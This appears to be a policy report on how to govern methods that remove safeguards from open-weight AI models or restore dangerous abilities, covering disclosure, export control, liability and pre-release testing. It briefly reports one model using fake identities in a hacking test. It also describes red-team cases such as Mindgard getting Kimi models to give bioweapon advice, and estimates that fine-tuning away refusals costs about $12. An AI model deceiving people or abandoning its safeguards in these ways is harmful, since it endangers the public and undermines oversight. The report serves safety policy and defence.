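Model hosts deal with weights that somebody has already used a method to alter. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj studied more than 8,000 online repositories of text models with their safeguards removed. Many repositories hold compressed copies of the same model, so the number of separate alterations is smaller. In his tests, 20 altered models complied with about 80% of unsafe requests, compared with about 19% for unaltered models.

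A model host could screen uploads without judging the research behind them, by running a standard set of harmful requests on each model and checking whether it refuses them. In practice, hosts seem to accept models that no longer refuse. Thousands remain available, often under names indicating that the uploader removed the refusals. People have legitimate reasons to want one, including safety testing and fiction, and a model that answers every request may still contain no dangerous information.

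Some hosts have been stricter about other kinds of harm. Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

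Tse and colleagues cite a Chinese standards body, TC260, which recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on clearer rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting uses. If the large hosts agreed on such rules, they could make altered models harder for casual users to find. The rules would have less effect on a competent group, which can alter the original model on its own once it has the method.

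### What the AI field has already tried

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with a version of 124 million parameters and ending with the full 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have contributed little to this outcome, since GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards and the two students' replica had been available since August.

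Staged release gave people time to study a new kind of model, but it is hard to apply to a method. A developer can publish a small model before a large one, but publishing a method usually reveals the whole idea at once. The nearest equivalent would be to publish results for a harmless ability first and hold back the tests on a dangerous one. Many elicitation papers already test their methods only on arithmetic, but a competent reader can try those methods on other abilities.

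In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It wanted researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work openly, research leaders to consider those consequences earlier, and conferences to review risky papers separately. NeurIPS had already begun asking for social impact statements in 2020, and its current ethics review resembles the separate review the Partnership recommended. But the Partnership couldn't require anyone to follow its recommendations, and no major AI conference seems to have a standing procedure for deciding whether to withhold part of a method.

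Coordinated disclosure has worked best where someone could fix the problem. It worked well in the 2025 DNA screening study because the suppliers' software could be updated and the researchers knew whom to tell. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, describes a case that went less smoothly. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard found that it could get two of Moonshot's Kimi models to ignore their safeguards and give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later and published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment.

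Moonshot then began an internal review and said it welcomed outside scrutiny. It also told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in its own tests. Both companies could be right, since a model can refuse almost everything and still comply with one well-designed approach. Mindgard sells security testing, which gives it a reason to publicise failures, and the report does not establish that the advice would have worked. Still, Moonshot left two emails unanswered and responded only after the publicity, which shows that a developer can ignore a private warning when it has no agreed procedure for answering one.

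Moonshot could use the finding to improve its own service and to train later models. But the 47 days of silence only delayed the publicity and did not protect copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

People who test hosted models also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, because a company's terms of use often forbid the kind of probing that finds dangerous behaviour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Several companies already made such promises for conventional security research, but these often didn't cover attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Many researchers supported the proposal, but it did not lead to a common rule across the industry.

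This protection matters less for open-weight models, because people can test a private copy without an account. It could still encourage them to report what they find to the developer before making it public, since testers who expect a legal threat in reply have a good reason not to.

### Publishing part of a method

Since full review would be slow and easy to avoid, a more realistic aim is to change how a few dangerous methods are published. The least disruptive choice is to publish the finding and keep the code private. Other researchers would learn that a safeguard had failed, roughly how much effort it took to defeat it, and which models were affected. The developer and governments could act on that information.

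How much protection withholding material gives depends on what is withheld. If the method is simple and the data are public, a coding agent may be able to rebuild the code from the abstract. The case for withholding is much stronger if the method depends on unpublished measurements, or on many small choices that took the authors months to get right. Before deciding, the authors could test this by giving an agent only the version they plan to publish and seeing whether it can reproduce the result. This would give them some evidence instead of a guess about readers' skill, although an agent's failure now is weak evidence that agents will still fail a year later.

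Delaying publication is another option, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. In the invented example from the section on attackers and defenders, publication did 3 units of net harm a month, and others would have taken 60 months to find the method. A three-month delay reduces the total harm only from 180 units to 171, which hardly justifies the wait. But if defenders use those months to improve the screening of DNA orders, they might cut the attackers' gain from 5 units a month to 2. The attackers' gain would then equal the defenders' gain, so publication after the delay would do no net harm.

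A delay should therefore have a stated purpose and a fixed end. Three months might be enough for developers to run a new method on the models they are about to release, because the leading companies release new versions every few months. The delay would not help with older weights. A fixed end also stops a developer from dragging out the process with repeated requests for more time, as deadlines do in software security.

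Managed access would give the full method to people who can use it for defence. There is a fairly detailed design for the reviewing side of this, though its authors had a different problem in mind. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, are concerned with companies that publish claims about the safety of a model and withhold the evidence. They propose three levels of disclosure:

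- public, where anyone can get the material needed to repeat the test
- controlled, where a confidential panel examines the material and the public gets a summary
- restricted, where not even the panel can see it and the authors may make only a weak claim.

The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from national AI safety institutes and from academics with no ties to the companies. Members would serve for three years, stay out of cases involving anyone they had worked with in the previous five years, and record what they reviewed. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with at most five papers per conference cycle. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, so such a panel could handle only rare cases, which someone else would have to identify.

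The same arrangement could work for elicitation methods. Suppose a university group finds that $500 of computing restores a dangerous ability that a developer had filtered out of a released model. The group gives the paper and the code to the panel, which repeats the experiment on secure machines. The group then publishes the paper with the result, the cost and the panel's confirmation that the method works, but without the instructions. Developers of other filtered models can ask to have the method run on their next release.

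Some of the necessary institutions already exist and work together. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. But the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a method that reaches only British and American evaluators won't improve Moonshot's or Z.AI's safeguards. Sharing it with the companies would mean more people could leak or misuse it. As a compromise, the evaluators could use the method to test the companies' models and return only the results, although a developer might reasonably refuse to hand over an unreleased model to a foreign government.

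### Large laboratories and their critics

Review could easily favour large laboratories. They have lawyers and staff to handle the paperwork, and they can keep using their own unpublished methods. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that strict rules would leave less established researchers struggling to comply. A company might also serve on a panel that decides whether its rivals can publish, or it might learn about their work before anyone else.

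The best reply is to keep the scope narrow. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that under their proposed rules, most authors would need only minutes to establish that their paper is exempt, while those whose papers are covered might need several hours. An elicitation rule could work similarly, with a short question about cost and dangerous abilities that nearly every paper would pass. Excluding company employees from the panel deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. These measures answer the objection fairly well for a handful of papers a year, but not for a system that covered all research on steering or fine-tuning, because small groups would spend much of their time proving that their work was harmless.

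The objection about critics is harder to answer. An elicitation paper often shows that a company's safeguards are weaker than it said, which gives the company a reason to call the paper dangerous. Limited transparency already makes outside criticism difficult. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index in which leading AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. Evaluators can also lose access. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't give the model to AISI, which had reported in July that an earlier model used fake identities in a hacking test. Anthropic didn't explain the decision or link it to those findings, so the reason may be unrelated. But evaluators who depend on a company's permission have to consider how the company might respond to a critical report.

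A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from critics who have already downloaded it. A badly designed review would give the developer back some power over its critics. The developer should therefore get a warning and a chance to comment, but no right to block the paper or extend the deadline. The authors should always be free to publish that a safeguard failed and how badly. The panel would review only the instructions, and if it missed its deadline, the authors could publish those too.

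Under the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a company would also have to show its evidence to someone before it could use a conference paper to argue that its model is safe enough to release. One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the prestige of a peer-reviewed safety claim gives companies a reason to comply, and that readers can learn something about a claim if the company can't meet even the standard for confidential review.

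Confidential review still puts critics at a disadvantage, because when the instructions are secret, a company can dispute the result and outsiders can't check who is right. They have to trust the panel, whose members come from a small field where many people have worked together. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that capture and leaks are real risks and rely on the rules about terms, conflicts and records to contain them. The disadvantage to critics isn't worth accepting for a method that removes refusals, since dozens of alternatives are already public, but it could be for a cheap method that restored missing biological knowledge, if its authors were willing to take part.

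## What law can do about methods, tools and instructions

Panels, embargoes and managed access work only for authors who agree to them. A law can compel the others, but few laws mention methods for altering AI models. Courts and officials would have to apply rules written for other things: export controls, bans on certain tools, duties on people who modify models, and liability for harm that other people do.

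### Export control and published work

American export rules cover technology and software as well as goods. They can require a licence to send an item abroad, or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States, such as a student in the same laboratory. Most technology needs no licence for most destinations, and the control list has no entry for elicitation methods.

Even with such an entry, the rules would miss most research because of an exclusion for published information. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, unclassified technology and software fall outside the rules once someone has made them public without restricting how people pass them on. Posting them on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript, data set or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or conference organisers, provided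 the author intends it to become public if accepted. An American group with a dangerous method could therefore submit it to a journal abroad without asking anyone. (The Dutch government, by contrast, insisted on a licence for the H5N1 manuscript.)

The exclusion has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the rules after publication, and so do files for making a gun or its frame, but only if they are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The government could write a similar exception for code that restores a specified dangerous ability when someone runs it, without covering papers. Coding agents have made the distinction between code and papers less useful, because they can rebuild some programs from a paper.

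The exclusion also favours open release over managed access. A group that posts its method for everyone is outside the rules, while a group that gives it only to vetted applicants abroad has not published it and may need a licence. This hardly matters while no control covers elicitation methods. But if the government added one without an exemption for defenders, it would burden groups that carefully vet recipients more than groups that release their methods to anyone.

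### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export control against an AI model, a step that HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) links to reports that users could override the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 and generate cybersecurity threats. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the step unprecedented.

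Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The department then eased the order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press) quotes a letter allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign employees. By 1 July the government was lifting the controls on both models, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

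The order restricted the models but not the bypass. This was heavy-handed but effective, because a company can switch off a hosted model in a day. The same order would achieve very little against an open-weight model, because published weights fall under the exclusion and copies are already abroad.

Cyber Security News, a trade news site, traces the order partly to a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A method could arguably be such a technology, so the department might try to send a similar letter to a laboratory that holds an unpublished method. The department would have to learn about the method first, and the laboratory could challenge the letter in court as a restriction on speech.

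### What security researchers won at Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 its members added controls connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change what the computer does. They were mainly worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

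The control on development technology alarmed people who look for security flaws to fix them. An early critique in Just Security, a law and policy forum, warned that governments would struggle to write rules that covered spyware such as FinFisher but not information about vulnerabilities. The US government proposed its version of the control in May 2015, and WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a "deluge" of objections. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that the rule would have covered many essential research tools, including demonstrations that a flaw is exploitable. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

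Security experts then joined the international negotiations. One of them writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that two technical specialists attended the working group's meetings from June 2016 until the vote in December 2017. The members agreed to exempt information shared across borders to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, according to Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* reports that the later American rule has the same exemptions. The rule also created a licence exception for legitimate cybersecurity exports, according to the law firm WSGR.

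Enforcement has concentrated on sellers. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. There is no well-known case of a similar prosecution for publishing a security paper.

A general method for steering or fine-tuning wouldn't meet the Wassenaar definitions, because it isn't designed for intrusion. An open-weight model fine-tuned specifically to write intrusion software might meet them, because the controls cover software specially modified to generate such software. But Wassenaar has its own exclusion for technology and software in the public domain, so uploading the altered weights for anyone to download would probably take them outside the controls.

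The episode is a useful precedent for drafting. It took four years to repair wording that had seemed sensible to the negotiators, and the repair exempted particular activities instead of trying to define a harmless tool. An exemption modelled on vulnerability disclosure would have to be adapted for elicitation methods so that it protects people who test a model and warn others about it, even when no one can fix the copies in circulation.

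### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of its owner.

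Most attention went to the limits for models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that a large model's core technology is restricted if the model was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below it, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten.

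The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 therefore expects no real restriction on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi and Qwen. ERNIE 5.0 doesn't qualify for the exemption because Baidu keeps its weights private. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that customers abroad can keep using restricted models through an API, but installing one overseas counts as an export.

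Two other entries are closer to elicitation. The draft would ban the export of techniques for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of techniques for finding vulnerabilities with AI. Both entries cover methods, regardless of which model they are used on. A technique that brought out a model's ability to write malware could plausibly fall under the ban. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry's reason is that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure and national defence systems.

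It is less clear whether a researcher could publish such a technique for the first time, because the exemption covers technology that is already public. Xinhua's Chinese-language account describes automatic licences for releasing new AI technology as open source, which officials would grant practically on declaration. These licences presumably apply to restricted technology, because it makes little sense to license technology that is banned from export. A Chinese researcher might then be free to cite a published malware technique but not to post a new one. The final wording, or the first decisions under it, could settle this.

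Early enforcement has been mild. Nine days after the announcement, Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the two companies could take their models abroad. An account linked to state television said AI companies could keep selling "as usual".

Export control in China and elsewhere also has the weakness that it governs only transfers to foreigners, so it does not cover a citizen who misuses a method at home.

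### Bans on tools

Some laws prohibit making or distributing a tool even if nobody has used it to do harm. Most of these laws distinguish criminal tools from ordinary ones by the maker's purpose.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits getting around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately prohibits supplying a tool for doing so if the tool was designed primarily for that purpose, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The law permanently exempts some reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, but these only allow people to get around a lock, not to supply tools for it. In 2024 researchers asked for a temporary exemption to cover testing AI models for bias and other faults. The Librarian refused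 after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms of use.

The law has caused trouble for researchers before. In 2001 the recording industry warned a team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that presenting a paper on defeating digital music protection could expose them to legal action. The team withdrew the paper from one conference and, after going to court, presented it at another that summer. The same year, federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas to speak about weaknesses in e-book protection. A jury acquitted his employer in 2002.

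Section 1201 probably doesn't cover elicitation from an open-weight model. A person who downloads the weights with the developer's permission already has access to them. Training the model to refuse restricts what it writes rather than access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201 is much more likely to cover a tool for breaking the encryption on a stolen copy of private weights.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, goes further in its Article 6. It requires countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers, if the person intends someone to use it for such an offence. A prosecutor therefore has to prove both the tool's purpose and the defendant's intent. The article doesn't impose liability for work without a criminal purpose, such as authorised testing, and countries can opt out of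 much of it.

Some security professionals challenged Germany's version in the Constitutional Court. The court dismissed their complaint in 2009, reasoning that a program is illegal only if its developer made it with offences in mind, not merely because criminals could use it. Britain's version is wider because it also covers supplying an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it for an offence. In 2017 a British court used the country's computer misuse law to jail Adam Mudd, who as a teenager had built and sold a service that customers used for well over a million attacks on websites.

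An elicitation method contributes to an attack less directly than these tools do, because it changes a model that may then help with the attack. A model that someone fine-tuned for hacking and advertised to criminals could well meet the Article 6 test, but a paper on recovering hidden arithmetic ability could not, even if a criminal later applied its method to hacking.

### The British offences on AI and child abuse imagery

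Britain has drafted a ban aimed specifically at altered AI models. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It would also extend a 2015 offence of possessing a manual on child abuse to cover advice on creating such images. The House of Lords was still debating the bill in early 2026. Ministers usually bring such offences into force some time after a bill becomes law, so anyone relying on them would need to check that the bill has passed and that the offences are in force.

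The words "made or adapted" limit the offence to tools built or changed for the prohibited purpose. A general image model can produce many kinds of picture, so an ordinary user who has a copy commits no offence under this test. Someone who fine-tunes that model on abuse images has adapted it for the prohibited purpose. Without the purpose test, the offence could cover anyone who owned a capable image generator, and perhaps anyone who wrote a paper on fine-tuning one.

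Even this narrow law needed an exception for testers. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised companies and child protection organisations check whether models could generate such images, since testers otherwise risked committing an offence. The amendment would not protect independent researchers who lack authorisation.

The offence is a poor template for most elicitation methods. It concerns an output that nobody may lawfully create, so a tool specialised for producing it has almost no legitimate use. In biology and computer security, elicitation methods do have legitimate uses. A model adapted to find software flaws is useful to defenders, and a test of whether filtered virology knowledge can return is useful to the next developer. A ban on methods "made or adapted" to restore dangerous abilities would cover the safety tests described in earlier sections, unless it also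 required criminal intent.

### When altering a model makes someone its provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

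A standard estimate of the computing used for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. This takes about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the threshold for a modifier is 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which is plenty for removing refusals. That takes about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or one part in 170,000 of the threshold. If each processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the fine-tuning costs about $12 of computing. Reaching the threshold would cost about $2 million.

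Restoring missing knowledge takes more training but still falls far short of the one-third threshold. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their filtered protein models on at most 1.4 billion tokens, whereas a third of the original training would be 105 billion, 75 times as much. Their models would probably fall outside the rules anyway, because the guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose only if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

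Steering involves no retraining, so the amount to compare with the threshold is essentially zero. A person who only publishes a method hasn't modified a model or put one on the market, so the duties wouldn't apply to them, however well the method worked.

If a modifier can't find out how much computing the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model in the most capable class, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold and did not rule out changing it. It could enforce providers' duties only from August 2026, so there has been little time for cases.

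The threshold sensibly spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for their own work, but it is a poor measure of danger because the modifications that take the least compute are often the ones that remove safeguards. A rule could instead depend on what the modification changes. For instance, it could place duties on anyone who distributes a model after deliberately restoring a listed dangerous ability. Someone would have to test for the ability, which is harder than calculating compute, and the rule would still apply only to the altered model, not to the paper that explained how to make it.

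### Liability for what other people do

A court can also make someone pay for harm after it happens. In most American states, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Another person's crime often breaks the causal link, but if the crime was foreseeable and the defendant's carelessness made it easier, a court may hold both the defendant and the criminal responsible.

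Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent:

$$B < PL$$

$B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss, assuming the precaution would remove the risk. Suppose posting the code for a method adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10,000, and a group could probably keep the code private for less than that. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is $10 and the group can reasonably post the code. Nobody can currently estimate the chance well enough to know which case applies.

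Causation would be just as hard to prove. Dozens of methods remove refusals, so the victim would struggle to show that any one of them made a difference. The claim would be stronger for a rare method that restored knowledge a developer had filtered out, particularly if investigators found the author's code on the attacker's machine.

Courts have mostly protected people who publish information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. But the court suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be different.

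In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), by contrast, an appeals court ruled that the constitutional protection of speech did not bar a suit against the publisher of a manual on contract murder. A hired killer had followed the manual, and his victims' relatives sued. For the purposes of the case, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. It later settled. The case is unusual because of that concession, which an author who publishes a method to warn developers would not make. Knowing that some unknown reader might misuse a paper is also much weaker evidence against its author than an intent to help that reader.

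A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and according to its preamble, information, including bare source code, is not a product. A research group that posts its code for free therefore seems safe from such claims, while a company that sells an altered model may not be.

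Liability has an advantage over licensing because it applies only after something goes wrong, so it leaves harmless research alone. But it deters the worst outcomes least. A student who causes a billion dollars of damage can't pay for most of it, and a pseudonymous author may never appear in court. Universities and companies have more to lose, so they might respond by reviewing risky papers before release, or by discouraging useful ones.

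### The H-bomb article

In the United States, any attempt to control publication must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, where the government prevents someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards.

In March 1979, the government obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb was designed. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never saw a secret document. Judge Robert Warren issued the order because he thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while the harm to the magazine from wrongly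 forbidding it would be less final.

That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that set out similar ideas. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it is a weak precedent.

The government would find it harder to block an elicitation paper in court than it did in the hydrogen bomb case. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, and few methods bring out an ability nearly as destructive as a hydrogen bomb. Even in the hydrogen bomb case, the restraint on publication lasted only about six months before independent rediscovery of the information ended it.

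### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, which led to a different set of cases. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book on cryptography and a disk holding the same source code that was printed in the book. Officials allowed the book but required a licence for the disk. A district court accepted this distinction in 1996, and the case later ended without a final ruling on it.

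Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program with a paper explaining it. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was expression, at least as cryptographers used it, and that the government's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that what the code does may justify some regulation.

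In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine under Section 1201 for posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. Under this approach, a rule must serve a substantial government interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

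By that reasoning, a file of altered weights or a low-rank adapter would probably receive less protection than a paper. People read source code to learn how something works, but hardly anyone can learn much by reading a billion numbers. Courts haven't settled the status of weights, and a judge might instead compare them to a book that needs a machine to read it.

### Ideas, code and intent

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds that a few hundred dollars of training restores a dangerous ability in a filtered open-weight model. She writes a paper that explains the principle and reports the cost. The government would find it very hard to stop her from publishing it, because the paper is expression on a matter of public concern and export rules don't cover it once it is public.

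She could also post a program that carries out the whole procedure automatically. The program has some protection as speech, but *Corley* suggests that Congress could restrict its distribution with a narrow law aimed at what the program does. No such law exists for elicitation methods. A law that covered only complete, working code for restoring specified abilities, and exempted testers, might survive a challenge, but one that covered every fine-tuning script almost certainly wouldn't.

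Finally, she might send the program to someone who has told her that he wants to make a weapon and kill people. Her motive and knowledge would then matter far more than the method's novelty. A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction, either intending it to be used for a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2020 a court sentenced Jarrett Smith, a soldier who had shared bomb-making instructions online, to 30 months under that law. Courts have not tested whether a program that restores a model's knowledge counts as information about making a weapon, but if she helped him knowingly, prosecutors could also charge her with aiding his crime or conspiring with him.

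## Overseeing the models and the defences around them

Current law does little about a researcher who posts a method openly and means no harm. The main alternative is to leave methods unregulated, assume that every useful one will eventually become public, and decide which models to release accordingly. Before publishing weights, a developer would have to show that the model stays acceptably safe even when people apply next year's methods to it.

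Thousands of researchers could invent an elicitation method, but only a few companies can train a leading open-weight model, and each must decide whether to release the weights. A rule governing that decision does not have to define an elicitation method, and it leaves researchers free to publish. It also accounts for methods that publication review would never see, such as one that a criminal group or an intelligence service keeps secret. Open publication helps because testers can try every known method on a model before its developer releases the weights.

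### Testing before release as a duty

A duty to test a model means little unless it specifies how hard the tester has to try, because asking a few dangerous questions and stopping when the model refuses could count as a test. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of people by what they could do with open weights. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made software. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build tools around it, and well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer.

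They want developers to judge an open-weight model by what the well-resourced group could get out of it. A tester should at least match the professional teams, because one team can alter the model and publish the result for everyone. The case for testing beyond that level is weaker, since a government with that much data and computing power could probably train its own dangerous model.

The tester also needs the weights, the activations and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Tests that look only at a model's answers give a lower bound on what it could do in the worst case. Altering the model brings testers closer to the most it could do, so Tse and colleagues treat fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before an open-weight release. These tests seem affordable, since OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a million dollars or more, while the *International AI Safety Report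 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions.

Deciding who should do the testing is harder. The developer knows the model best but has usually spent heavily on it and wants to release it. Outside testers have less at stake but depend on the developer for access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

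The developer should also say in advance which results would stop a release, because it is easy to justify going ahead once the model is finished. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model in full, provided the risk remains acceptable for altered copies as well as the original. In the yellow zone, it limits release to vetted users or opens access in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes similar tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe.

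### A margin for methods that don't exist yet

Even an excellent test covers only the methods that exist when someone runs it. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability is scored from 0 to 100, and experts set the danger threshold at 50. The developer tries every known method on its new model and gets a score of 40. New methods then add 8 points a year, although nobody changes the weights. The score reaches 50 after 15 months and 64 after three years.

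The company can retest a hosted model every six months. If the model scores 44 and then 48, the next score will probably be above the threshold, and the company can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model before that happens. Retesting an open-weight model gives the same scores, but the developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

An open-weight model therefore needs its whole margin on the day of release. If $L$ is the danger line, $g$ the number of points that new methods add each year and $T$ the number of years the model has to stay below the line, its score at release must satisfy

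$$S \le L - gT$$

The answer depends heavily on $g$. The table uses the same danger line of 50 and the same starting score of 40.

| Points added each year | Score after three years | Time until the model reaches 50 | Highest score at release that is safe for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 30 months | 38 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 months | 26 |
| 12 | 76 | 10 months | 14 |

Nobody knows the real value of $g$ for any dangerous ability. The gpt-oss results suggest that it is small for models that developers have already trained heavily, but that was one test of one model. Progress may also be uneven. If two years passed with no gains and then one method added 20 points, a yearly average would be a poor guide.

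Researchers could start measuring how much elicitation methods improve each year. They still have the weights of open models from 2023 and the papers on elicitation published since then, so they could run each year's best methods on the same old models and see how much the scores rise. Some newer methods may suit newer models better, which would make the estimate too low, but it would still be a better basis for a safety margin than a guess.

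The choice of $T$ is partly arbitrary, because copies of the weights can last indefinitely. A limit of a few years is still reasonable, since stronger open-weight models will probably have overtaken the old one by then, and people looking for dangerous help would use those instead.

The danger line can also move. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be acceptable in a society with good defences and unacceptable in one without them. In the example, if better defences raised the line by 3 points a year, the model would cross it after two years instead of 15 months.

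### What developers promise about later gains

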